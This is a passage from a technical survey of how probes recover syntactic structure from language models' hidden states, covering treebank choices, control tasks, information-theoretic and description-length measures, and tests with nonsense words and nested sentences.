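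Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on both versions of treebanks in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and ELMo. They scored directed trees, so a link counted as correct only if the head was right. On average, BERT scored 3 points higher with Universal Dependencies at layer 7, and 4 points higher when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the gap was over ten points in some layers. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, scores tended to be higher with the other version, mostly in the lowest and highest layers.

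The researchers tested whether the gap came from differences in treebank size or from SUD trees being harder to learn. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, left the gap almost unchanged. Full parsers that adjusted BERT's own weights found 89.9% of heads under Universal Dependencies and 89.6% under SUD, so SUD trees aren't harder to learn in general.

Tree height, the number of links from the root to the deepest word, explained more. It averages 4.2 in the Universal Dependencies treebanks and 5.9 in the SUD ones. Across languages, the increase in height from Universal Dependencies to SUD correlated at 0.82 with the advantage of Universal Dependencies. Basque, Finnish and Turkish use word endings for much of what English expresses with prepositions, so each language's trees have similar heights in both versions.

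BERT's higher scores on Universal Dependencies may come from the probe rather than from BERT itself. A taller tree has longer distances and greater depths to fit, which would make it harder for this kind of probe whatever the model encodes. The gap almost vanished with full parsers, which use a different method. That fits this explanation, though those parsers also changed BERT.

### Phrases instead of links

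Many linguists describe sentences by constituency, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. "The cat" is a noun phrase inside the prepositional phrase "by the cat", which is inside the noun phrase "the mouse by the cat". Distances between words can't represent this nesting directly, because the phrases are extra nodes in the tree and have no hidden states of their own.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that linear classifiers could recover constituency structure from language models, even for nonsensical sentences. The four models tested performed about equally well, with slightly different predictions. So the success of dependency probes is no evidence that models organise sentences by dependencies in particular, because the same hidden states also support a description in terms of phrases, and the two descriptions have much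 in common.

### Distinctions that dependency trees leave out

Generative linguists, who work in the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, propose structure that ordinary dependency trees omit, including silent words and words that have moved. In "She seems to sleep", many of them hold that "she" started out as the subject of "to sleep" and moved up to the main clause. In "She tries to sleep", they put a silent pronoun before "to sleep". Ordinary dependency trees link the words in the same way in both sentences.

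Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in LLMs*, tested whether models represent syntactic structure beyond dependency trees. Kennedy trained a probe on ordinary dependency trees, then applied it to pairs of sentences whose dependency trees match but whose generative structures differ. The probe's predicted distances differed in the direction that generative theory predicts, and this difference can't come from the dependency trees.

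In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) extended this method to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested phase theory, on which a sentence is built in stages called phases, and most of a phase becomes inaccessible once it is complete. In their questions, "what" is the object of the last verb and has moved to the front, crossing a different number of phase boundaries in each type:

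| Question | Embedded clause | Boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | bare | 1 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | infinitival | 2 |
| What did she think he ate? | finite | 3 |

They made 1,000 such triples and measured two probe distances, one from "what" to the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and one from that subject to its verb. By their analysis, the first pair is two links apart in the dependency tree and the second pair is one link apart in all three questions.

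The distance from "what" to the subject was larger in finite clauses than in bare ones in all 13 models, by a median of 0.10 to 0.50 depending on the model. The distance from the subject to its verb was 0.10 to 0.29 shorter in finite clauses than in bare ones, and 0.08 to 0.31 longer in infinitival clauses. These differences are modest, since the distances in bare clauses were around 2 to 3. Chen and Chin suggest that words within one completed phase are drawn together, which would explain why "he" and "ate" are closer in finite clauses.

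They ran two further tests:

- *Same first verb.* "Expect" can take both a finite and an infinitival clause. With "expect" in both, the subject was still closer to its verb in the finite clause in all 13 models. But in four of them the finite distance was no longer shorter than the bare one.
- *Swapped hidden states.* The researchers replaced the hidden state of the first verb with that of a verb from another type of question and left the words as they were. Both distances moved as predicted, for swaps in both directions, in 8 of the 13 models.

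The second test makes it hard to attribute the effect to the visible words alone. However, the subject–verb result may come from a difference in how two grammars analyze the sentence. Chen and Chin checked their tree distances with the parser spaCy, which labels "him" as the subject of "eat" in a phrase like "allow him to eat". The Universal Dependencies guidelines treat "him" as the object of "allow", which puts it two links from "eat", while "he" is one link from "ate". The probes were trained on a Universal Dependencies treebank, so they may have learned this difference. Swapping the first verb could also affect this difference, since the verb determines which analysis applies.

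The guidelines can't explain the result for "what", because they would put "what" closer to the subject in finite clauses, while the probes put it farther away. The result for "what" is therefore the stronger evidence for structure beyond dependency trees, although it is the less novel of the two findings.

The probes were also fairly weak. Their UUAS peaked between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the model, whereas Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes reached 0.82 for the much smaller BERT-large on the same treebank. Chen and Chin argue that this matters little because they compare distances within a single probe. That corrects for errors that affect all three questions equally, but it doesn't help if a probe is better at recognising subjects in common constructions like "he ate".

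### Which layer?

The choice of layer matters for most of these comparisons. Hall Maudslay and colleagues and White and colleagues both used the final layer of multilingual BERT, but Kulmizev and colleagues found that layers 7 and 8 worked best in that model. The parser's 11-point lead might be larger or smaller at those layers. Choosing the best layer for each finding is also a problem, because the best layers can differ. Chen and Chin found that the finite and infinitival effects on the distance from "what" peaked at different layers in all 13 of their models, so they reported the share of layers that showed each effect.

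*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the differences between layers to study how a tree takes shape. At each layer, the probe receives a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it, with weights learned in training. If *S*(*ℓ*) is the UUAS at layer *ℓ*, the expected layer is

Σ *ℓ* · (*S*(*ℓ*) − *S*(*ℓ* − 1)) / Σ (*S*(*ℓ*) − *S*(*ℓ* − 1))

which is the average layer at which the improvement happens. If UUAS rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over three layers, the gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the expected layer is (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.4 = 1.75.

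The researchers calculated this separately for links inside phrases, such as between "the" and "mouse", and for links between the main verb and its direct dependents. They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, parsed automatically, and repeated the training with five seeds. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the links inside phrases appeared in lower layers than the links to the main verb. In two sizes of GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth.

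So the layer where syntax is found depends on the model and on which links one counts. The layer where links form may also affect whether a model rates a grammatical verb form as more probable than an ungrammatical one. When BERT-base got this wrong, its links to the main verb had tended to form unusually early, while in BERT-large's errors they formed late. But the models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentence pairs, and their patterns were opposite, so the idea of an ideal layer for these links is still speculative.

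### From linguistic features to hidden states

All the probes above predict syntax from hidden states. A high score means that the information is there, but it doesn't show how much of the hidden state is devoted to it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a list of linguistic features. Its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in hidden states that the prediction misses:

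unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

The researchers then remove one group of features, retrain the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase measures what that group contributes beyond the others. If part of speech helped only because it correlates with word identity, removing it would not raise the unexplained variance as long as word identity stayed in.

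The two directions can rank properties differently, as they did for the speech model wav2vec2. An ordinary probe identified the speaker from the model's hidden states with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more to the hidden states than the speaker's identity did.

For BERT, the lexical features were 100-number word vectors that ignore context. The syntactic features were part of speech, type of link, word depth, tree height, word position and sentence length. Removing either group raised the unexplained variance at every layer, and removing the lexical group raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information that word identity can't account for.

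The lexical group may do better in this comparison partly because it is larger. When the researchers compressed its word vectors to 25 numbers in a test on wav2vec2, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. The syntactic group includes word position and sentence length, which aren't syntax. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so some of the "syntactic" contribution could be position alone. The syntactic group also describes each word separately and doesn't record which word is linked to which, so the encoding probe in this form doesn't test for the tree that a structural probe recovers.

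## How can we tell what the model encodes from what the probe has learned?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from its own training and not from the language model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. This applies even to an untrained model, because random weights still turn different words in different contexts into different vectors.

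Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe for parts of speech on the output of an untrained recurrent network, similar to Hewitt and Manning's random layer. The probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. When they added a hidden layer to the probe, it was slightly more accurate on the untrained network (97.1%) than on ELMo's second layer (97.0%).

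The gap between the models was larger when probes had to find each word's head. Probes were 79.9% accurate on the untrained network, and 89.7% and 84.5% on the two ELMo layers. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, which an untrained baseline doesn't show.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang build the control task for parts of speech as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the treebank.
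2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as in the real data.
3. Relabel the treebank so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on other sentences.

A control task gives each word an arbitrary tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb and "the" as a number. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and memorize its tag. It has no basis for predicting the tags of words missing from its training set. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

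For dependency links, each word draws one of three rules at random: attach to yourself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The running example might come out like this:

| Word | Random rule | Head in the control task | True head |
|---|---|---|---|
| the₁ | last word | moves | mouse |
| mouse | itself | mouse | moves |
| by | first word | the₁ | cat |
| the₂ | last word | moves | cat |
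| cat | first word | the₁ | mouse |

The root, "moves", does not count towards the score. Both occurrences of "the" follow the same rule, as the method requires.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. The bilinear probe is the full-sized version of the head-word probe described earlier. The multilayer probes are neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

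| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Links | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but its tables show that this figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

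The multilayer probes score only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on parts of speech and can memorise far more, so the gain is not evidence that ELMo encodes more than the linear probe finds. They gain three to five points on dependency links, but they learn the random rules about as well as the real heads.

The selectivities for the two tasks aren't comparable. The link control has only three rules, so a random guess is right about a third of the time, whereas the part-of-speech control has 45 tags. Low selectivity on links therefore partly reflects an easy control task.

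### Which limits on a probe help?

Hewitt and Liang then restricted the probes in several ways to see which restrictions reduced memorising without harming the real task:

- *Fewer units or a lower rank* worked well for parts of speech. Cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2 but control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6, which raised selectivity to 16.6. A linear probe of rank 10 reached 33.0.
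- *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, worked best for most of the link probes. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, at a cost of 1.8 points of real accuracy.
- *Fewer training sentences* helped with parts of speech, presumably because real tags follow rules that a probe can pick up from few examples. On links, real accuracy fell too far.
- *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the input or the probe during training, was the most popular restriction at the time but did little for multilayer probes. It did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity on links from 6.6 to 16.7.
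- *Early stopping* had little effect on parts of speech but helped the multilayer link probes.

Selectivity can't determine which probe is best for predicting dependency links. Even after tuning, the probe with two hidden layers identified heads more accurately than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%) but was less selective (3.0 against 7.9). Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about syntax trees, and accept that a multilayer probe may sometimes be the better choice.

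Selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers. The linear part-of-speech probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first but 5.4 points more selective. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which lets a probe identify the word more easily and use it to guess the tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

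Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) builds a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and tests seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo, which the models' training data covered poorly.

### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity is wrong to treat accuracy on random labels as a property of the probe. Instead of using a separate classifier, they trained a prefix, a series of 200 artificial token vectors placed before the input, to make a frozen GPT-2 output the right tag. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained model and on a GPT-2 with random weights.

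| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained model, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6. Prompting scores barely higher than that on the untrained model, so it learns the least on its own by this test, although it learns the most by the control task.

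To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the untrained model. Accuracy fell for all three methods, to 7.7 for prompting, 45.7 for the multilayer probe and 35.8 for the linear one. A probe's accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, and any probe will be less selective on a model whose hidden states make words easy to identify.

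This weakens selectivity as a measure of the probe alone, but it doesn't show that prompting can't memorise, since the prefix learned arbitrary tags for most words when used with a trained model. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix may act like a set of small modules inserted between the model's layers, which noise in an untrained model would disrupt. If so, the prefix's failure with an untrained model shows that such a model is hard to steer, and is only weak evidence about how much a prefix can memorise.

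### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether it makes sense to separate the two kinds of learning at all. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a label *T* and a hidden state *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Their argument then takes three steps:

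1. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence *S* by a fixed procedure. Processing can lose information but never add any, so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).
2. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same hidden states, so someone with unlimited skill could work backwards from the states to the sentence. That is processing too, so *I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*).
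3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does, and we know this before training any probe. The same is true of an untrained model, since random weights also give different sentences different vectors.

The definition also reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between extracting syntax and learning the task.

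They also object to control tasks themselves. A control task gives each word the same label in every sentence, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. A lookup table is therefore the ideal solution to a control task. Selecting probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Each estimate came from the best of 50 trained multilayer probes. Multilingual BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and shows that the probes had too little data. For naming the type of a given link, BERT gave more information in all eleven languages, but the gain was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

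That figure understates the advantage. In English, the uncertainty about a link's type was 4.48 bits at first, 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. The probes did not have to find the links, only identify their types.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that a language model may be useful because it makes syntax easy to extract, even though it adds no information. They compare this to decrypting a document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the plain text is far more useful to any real reader.

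They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes *V*, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty becomes

*H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*T* | *R*) that any probe *f* in *V* can reach

where *f*(*T* | *R*) is the probability that the probe gives to the true label. Usable information can grow from layer to layer, and it can differ between a trained and an untrained model.

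The reply seems right, and Pimentel and colleagues largely anticipate it by urging the field to define and study ease of extraction. Their theorem does show that saying a model "contains" syntax is trivial unless one also specifies how simple a probe, or how few examples, it takes to extract the syntax.

### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction with a single number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

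In the online version of their method, Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without a probe, using log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Alice and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Each label after the first block takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label, so a label that the probe predicts correctly and confidently takes almost no bits.

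Take 800 words and 16 tags, so that an uncompressed tag costs 4 bits. The costs per word below are invented.

| Block | Training words so far | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 words | 0 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 3.5 = 350 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 200 × 1 = 200 | 200 × 3 = 600 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 | 400 × 2 = 800 |
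| Total bits | | 1,000 | 2,150 |

Sending everything uncompressed would take 3,200 bits. A probe trained on all 800 words might eventually predict both kinds of tag equally well, but the random tags took more than twice as many bits as the others because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov found such a case in ELMo's context-free layer. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags.

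A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes units that don't help enough to offset the penalty. On ELMo's first contextual layer, it shrank the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search for suitable sizes by hand.

Code length also separates trained from untrained models. When probes named the type of a link, accuracy was 94.0% with ELMo's first contextual layer and 90.3% with a randomised version, while the code was 43% longer with the randomised version. Code length results were also more stable across settings. The ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length was the same under all five seeds.

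The method still requires a choice of probe, since Alice and Bob must agree on a design. Voita and Titov ran the control task only for parts of speech, and in their dependency experiment they gave the probe the two linked words, so neither experiment measures how easily a probe can find a tree.

### Subtracting what the word gives away

Conditional probing gives a probe both the baseline vectors and the model's hidden states, then measures how much the hidden states improve on the baseline alone. The usual comparison, which subtracts the baseline's accuracy from that of the hidden states, can miss this improvement. Suppose a probe tags 90% of words correctly from context-free vectors and 85% from hidden states. The difference is −5 points, but the hidden states may have lost information about word identity while gaining information about ambiguous words. If a probe given both reaches 97%,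 the hidden states add seven points.

Hewitt and colleagues train one linear probe on the baseline vector joined to the hidden state, and another on the baseline vector joined to zeros. The difference in performance, measured in bits, is what the hidden state adds to the baseline.

In the ordinary comparison, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and its second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the two layers had 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between them therefore came from information already in the word vector, which fits what Hewitt and Liang suspected. For link types, the gap narrowed less, from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 12 contextual layers, part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't supply lasted into much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested.

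The baseline in conditional probing covers only the word being labelled. If the hidden state for "cat" records that the previous word was "the", the method counts this as information the model adds, although it is only the identity of a neighbouring word. Neighbouring words matter a lot for syntax, so the method controls for only part of what a probe can learn from word identities.

### Probing without training

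Another way to avoid this problem is to train no probe. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use BERT's ability to fill in hidden words. To measure how much "mouse" matters to "moves", they hide "moves" and record BERT's vector at that position. Then they hide "mouse" as well and record the vector again. The distance between the two vectors is their measure of this influence.

Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of influences, which has 30 entries for the running example. A standard parsing algorithm turns the table into a tree. Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct root and did the same for their baselines. The scores below are the percentage of words assigned the correct head.

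| Method | Sentences of up to 10 words | 1,000 general English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Each word attached to the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

No probe could have memorised anything here, so BERT's lead over its untrained version must come from its training. But the untrained version scores far below the simple chain, so it is much too easy a baseline. BERT's lead over the chain is modest, and Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly captures simple, local relations. When the direction of links is ignored, BERT found 52.1% of them in the general sentences and the chain found 39.9%. Some of the disagreement with the treebank was over how to analyse the grammar. For example, the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday".

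These scores are far below those of trained structural probes, though the test sentences differ. A low score is also ambiguous, because words can influence each other's predictions for reasons other than syntax. For example, "mouse" may help BERT predict "moves" because mice often move. The score also depends on how influence is measured. Using the change in the hidden word's probability lowered the score on short sentences from 58.6 to 52.7.

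### Repeated items in the test sets

The test data may be responsible for some of the success of untrained models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a classifier receives the vectors of one or two words or phrases and has to name a property or relation. Many test items also occurred in the training data. By their count, memorising would be enough for 97% of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank, 62% of the items on link types, and 68% of those asking whether two words are linked. (The first figure exceeds the 92% that a word's most frequent tag gives, so the count may include words that need context.)

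They removed these items and tested probes on BERT again, with the following accuracies:

| Task | Linear, trained BERT | Linear, untrained BERT | Multilayer, trained BERT | Multilayer, untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 83.3 | 24.8 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Type of link | 78.6 | 33.6 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Whether two words are linked | 64.5 | 63.1 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

The gap between trained and untrained models is now very large on the first two tasks, but it is somewhat exaggerated because the filter removes exactly the items that a memorising probe would get right.

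The last row bears most directly on trees, and there the gap is small. With RoBERTa, the linear probe even did slightly better on the untrained model. The design of the test probably explains why the linear scores are so poor. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' vectors before passing them to the probe, and a linear score of an average is just the sum of one score per word:

*w* · (*hᵢ* + *hⱼ*)/2 = (*w* · *hᵢ*)/2 + (*w* · *hⱼ*)/2

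Such a probe can learn only that some words are more likely to be in a linked pair. It can't check whether two words belong together. The multilayer probe can compare the two words, and with it the trained model leads by 6.7 points.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length may be unnecessary when datasets are large, since accuracy on filtered data already distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. This holds for most of their tasks, but the evidence that accuracy is enough is much weaker for finding links.

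### What would a fair control for trees be?

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still recommends reporting control-task baselines and using the simplest probe that works. But a control task is useful only if it tests for the shortcut the probe might be taking. Random tags test whether the probe has memorised words, whereas with syntax trees the greater worry is that it links words because they are close together in the sentence.

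A study of reasoning shows how to fit the control to the worry. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer at once. Their probe predicts which hidden states will lead to the correct answer. Since earlier ones succeed more often, the probe could do well just by working out how far into the reasoning a state comes from. They therefore trained probes on two kinds of false label:

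- In the *origin control*, all states at the same position in a task share one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position.
- In the *within-position control*, the real labels are shuffled among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and nothing else about the labels remains predictable.

Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control, so position alone explains little of the result.

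Trees are harder to randomise because changing one link can produce a structure that is no longer a tree. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that their control task for links doesn't produce trees. Attaching a word to itself is also meaningless for a structural probe, because the distance from a word to itself is always zero. Aduah and Meyer had a similar difficulty with multi-word names and whole sentences, so they used untrained models for those instead.

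Two untested designs would at least produce real trees. One gives each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length. Like the within-position control, this keeps the shapes of trees and the usual lengths of links, so a probe could learn only where links tend to fall. The probe's UUAS on the swapped trees would show how much of the original score could come from position alone.

The other would test for memorised words. It would give every distinct word a random rank, make the highest-ranked word in a sentence the root, and attach each other word to the nearest word that outranks it, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. Suppose the ranking from top to bottom is "cat", "the", "moves", "by", "mouse". In the running example, "moves" and both occurrences of "the" attach to "cat", "by" attaches to the second "the", and "mouse" attaches to the first. The result is always a tree,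 and a probe can predict it only if it has learned the ranks. But a linear map might fail on such trees for other reasons, which would make it look more selective than it is.

Neither design tests whether a probe links "mouse" to "moves" because the two words are a plausible pair. Nonsense words and models trained on shuffled text are better tests of this.

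## Do syntactic probes read structure, or words and their distance?

Replacing familiar words with invented ones removes clues from meaning, such as the fact that mice often move, but leaves the grammar intact.

### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set of Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem:

1. They took invented one-syllable words that look like English, from a list that another researcher had checked for plausibility.
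2. They added regular English endings, which gave 1,361 different words.
3. They went through the test sentences of the Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random invented words of the same grammatical type, such as plural nouns.

The running example might become "The plame by the frusk morbs". Words like "the" and "by" stay, as does the verb ending, so the tree doesn't change.

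Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and the parser, which came from the earlier comparison by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, by UUAS. If the probes relied on structure alone, they should have done equally well on both versions.

Two of the baselines, the chain of neighbours and the majority tree, do not use the words at all. For each sentence length, the majority tree combines the pairs of positions that are most often linked in the training data, so it predicts the same tree for every six-word sentence. This works fairly well because six words can form only 1,296 undirected trees, and some of them are much more common than others.

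The structural probe did worse on nonsense with all three models tested, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The table shows how far the probe's distance correlation exceeded that of the majority tree.

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonsense | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.057 |

With GPT-2, the probe's correlation on nonsense was 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584.

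The parser's UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. It still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline using word vectors that ignore context but include each word's position. So a good part of what these probes recover doesn't depend on familiar words, at least with BERT.

It is less clear that the rest depends on meaning. An invented word also lacks the grammatical information that a familiar word carries. "Mouse" is almost always a noun, but only the neighbouring words show that "plame" is one. The language model has also never encountered "plame" and may split it into unusual tokens, so its hidden states may be worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than the models. They wanted to train the probes on nonsense too, but had too few invented words.

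*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* avoids unfamiliar words by replacing a third or two thirds of the words with other real words that occur in the same grammatical setting. The replacements match the originals in part of speech, relation to the head and kinds of dependents. The probes for phrases stayed accurate on the altered text. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for some of the drop on Jabberwocky sentences, though those experiments also used different probes and a different grammar. The replacement method produced some sentences of doubtful grammaticality, such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group".

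These drops were measured on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. They may be smaller in newer models, if those handle unseen words better.

### Distance, depth and predictability

Diego-Simón and colleagues kept real words and varied the arrangement of the sentence. They trained structural probes and polar probes, which also give a link's direction and type, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The training sentences came from the same web treebank, which contains text from blogs, online journals and other sites. They then examined which true links the probes recovered, according to three properties:

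- the linear distance between the two words
- the depth of the head in the tree
- the surprisal of each word, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the language model gives the word in its context

Accuracy fell as distance and depth increased. For heads at depth 10, the probes did no better than distances computed directly between the raw hidden states, without a trained map. Surprisal made little difference.

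These properties may be related, so the researchers also trained a classifier on all of them to predict whether the polar probe would find a given link. Distance and depth were again the most useful predictors.

For a cleaner test, they generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar with a shared vocabulary. There were three main patterns, each with one to three levels of nesting:

| Pattern | Example with two levels |
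|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested simple sentences with added adverbs, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A linear distance of three was enough to lower accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4, so distance reduces accuracy even when no other noun could be mistaken for the subject. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. They suspect that the polar probe relies less on surface cues because it has to learn the type of each link.

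Centre embedding can vary depth while keeping distance fixed. The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects" in the table, are always neighbours, but each extra level of embedding puts them deeper in the tree. Accuracy on this link fell as depth increased. The raw hidden states did as well as the trained probes for this link, probably because the two words are adjacent.

When the deeper links are also the shorter ones, the probes' accuracy follows distance rather than depth. In the same example, the link between "fox" and "protects" is the deepest but spans only one position, while "cat" is five positions from "chases" and "mouse" is nine from "moves". The probes recovered the inner links more accurately than the outer ones.

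In right-branching sentences, every subject is the same distance from its verb. Accuracy declined with depth overall, but the probes did worst on the clauses in the middle. The researchers compare this to how people remember the first and last items of a list best, but they call the overall resemblance between probes and people superficial.

Because surprisal had little effect, Diego-Simón and colleagues expected probes to generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep links. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky results, but those involve unknown words rather than improbable ones. "Cat" may be surprising in a sentence about tax law, but the model still has plenty of information about how the word behaves grammatically.

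The probes did learn more than the distance between words. Overall, they recovered links far more accurately than a baseline that used linear distance plus a little random noise, and they also did better than the raw hidden states. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) similarly compared the usual probe scores for models trained on spoken Dutch with results for trees that link only neighbouring words. They concluded that the scores reflected at least some syntax.

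### A noun next to the verb

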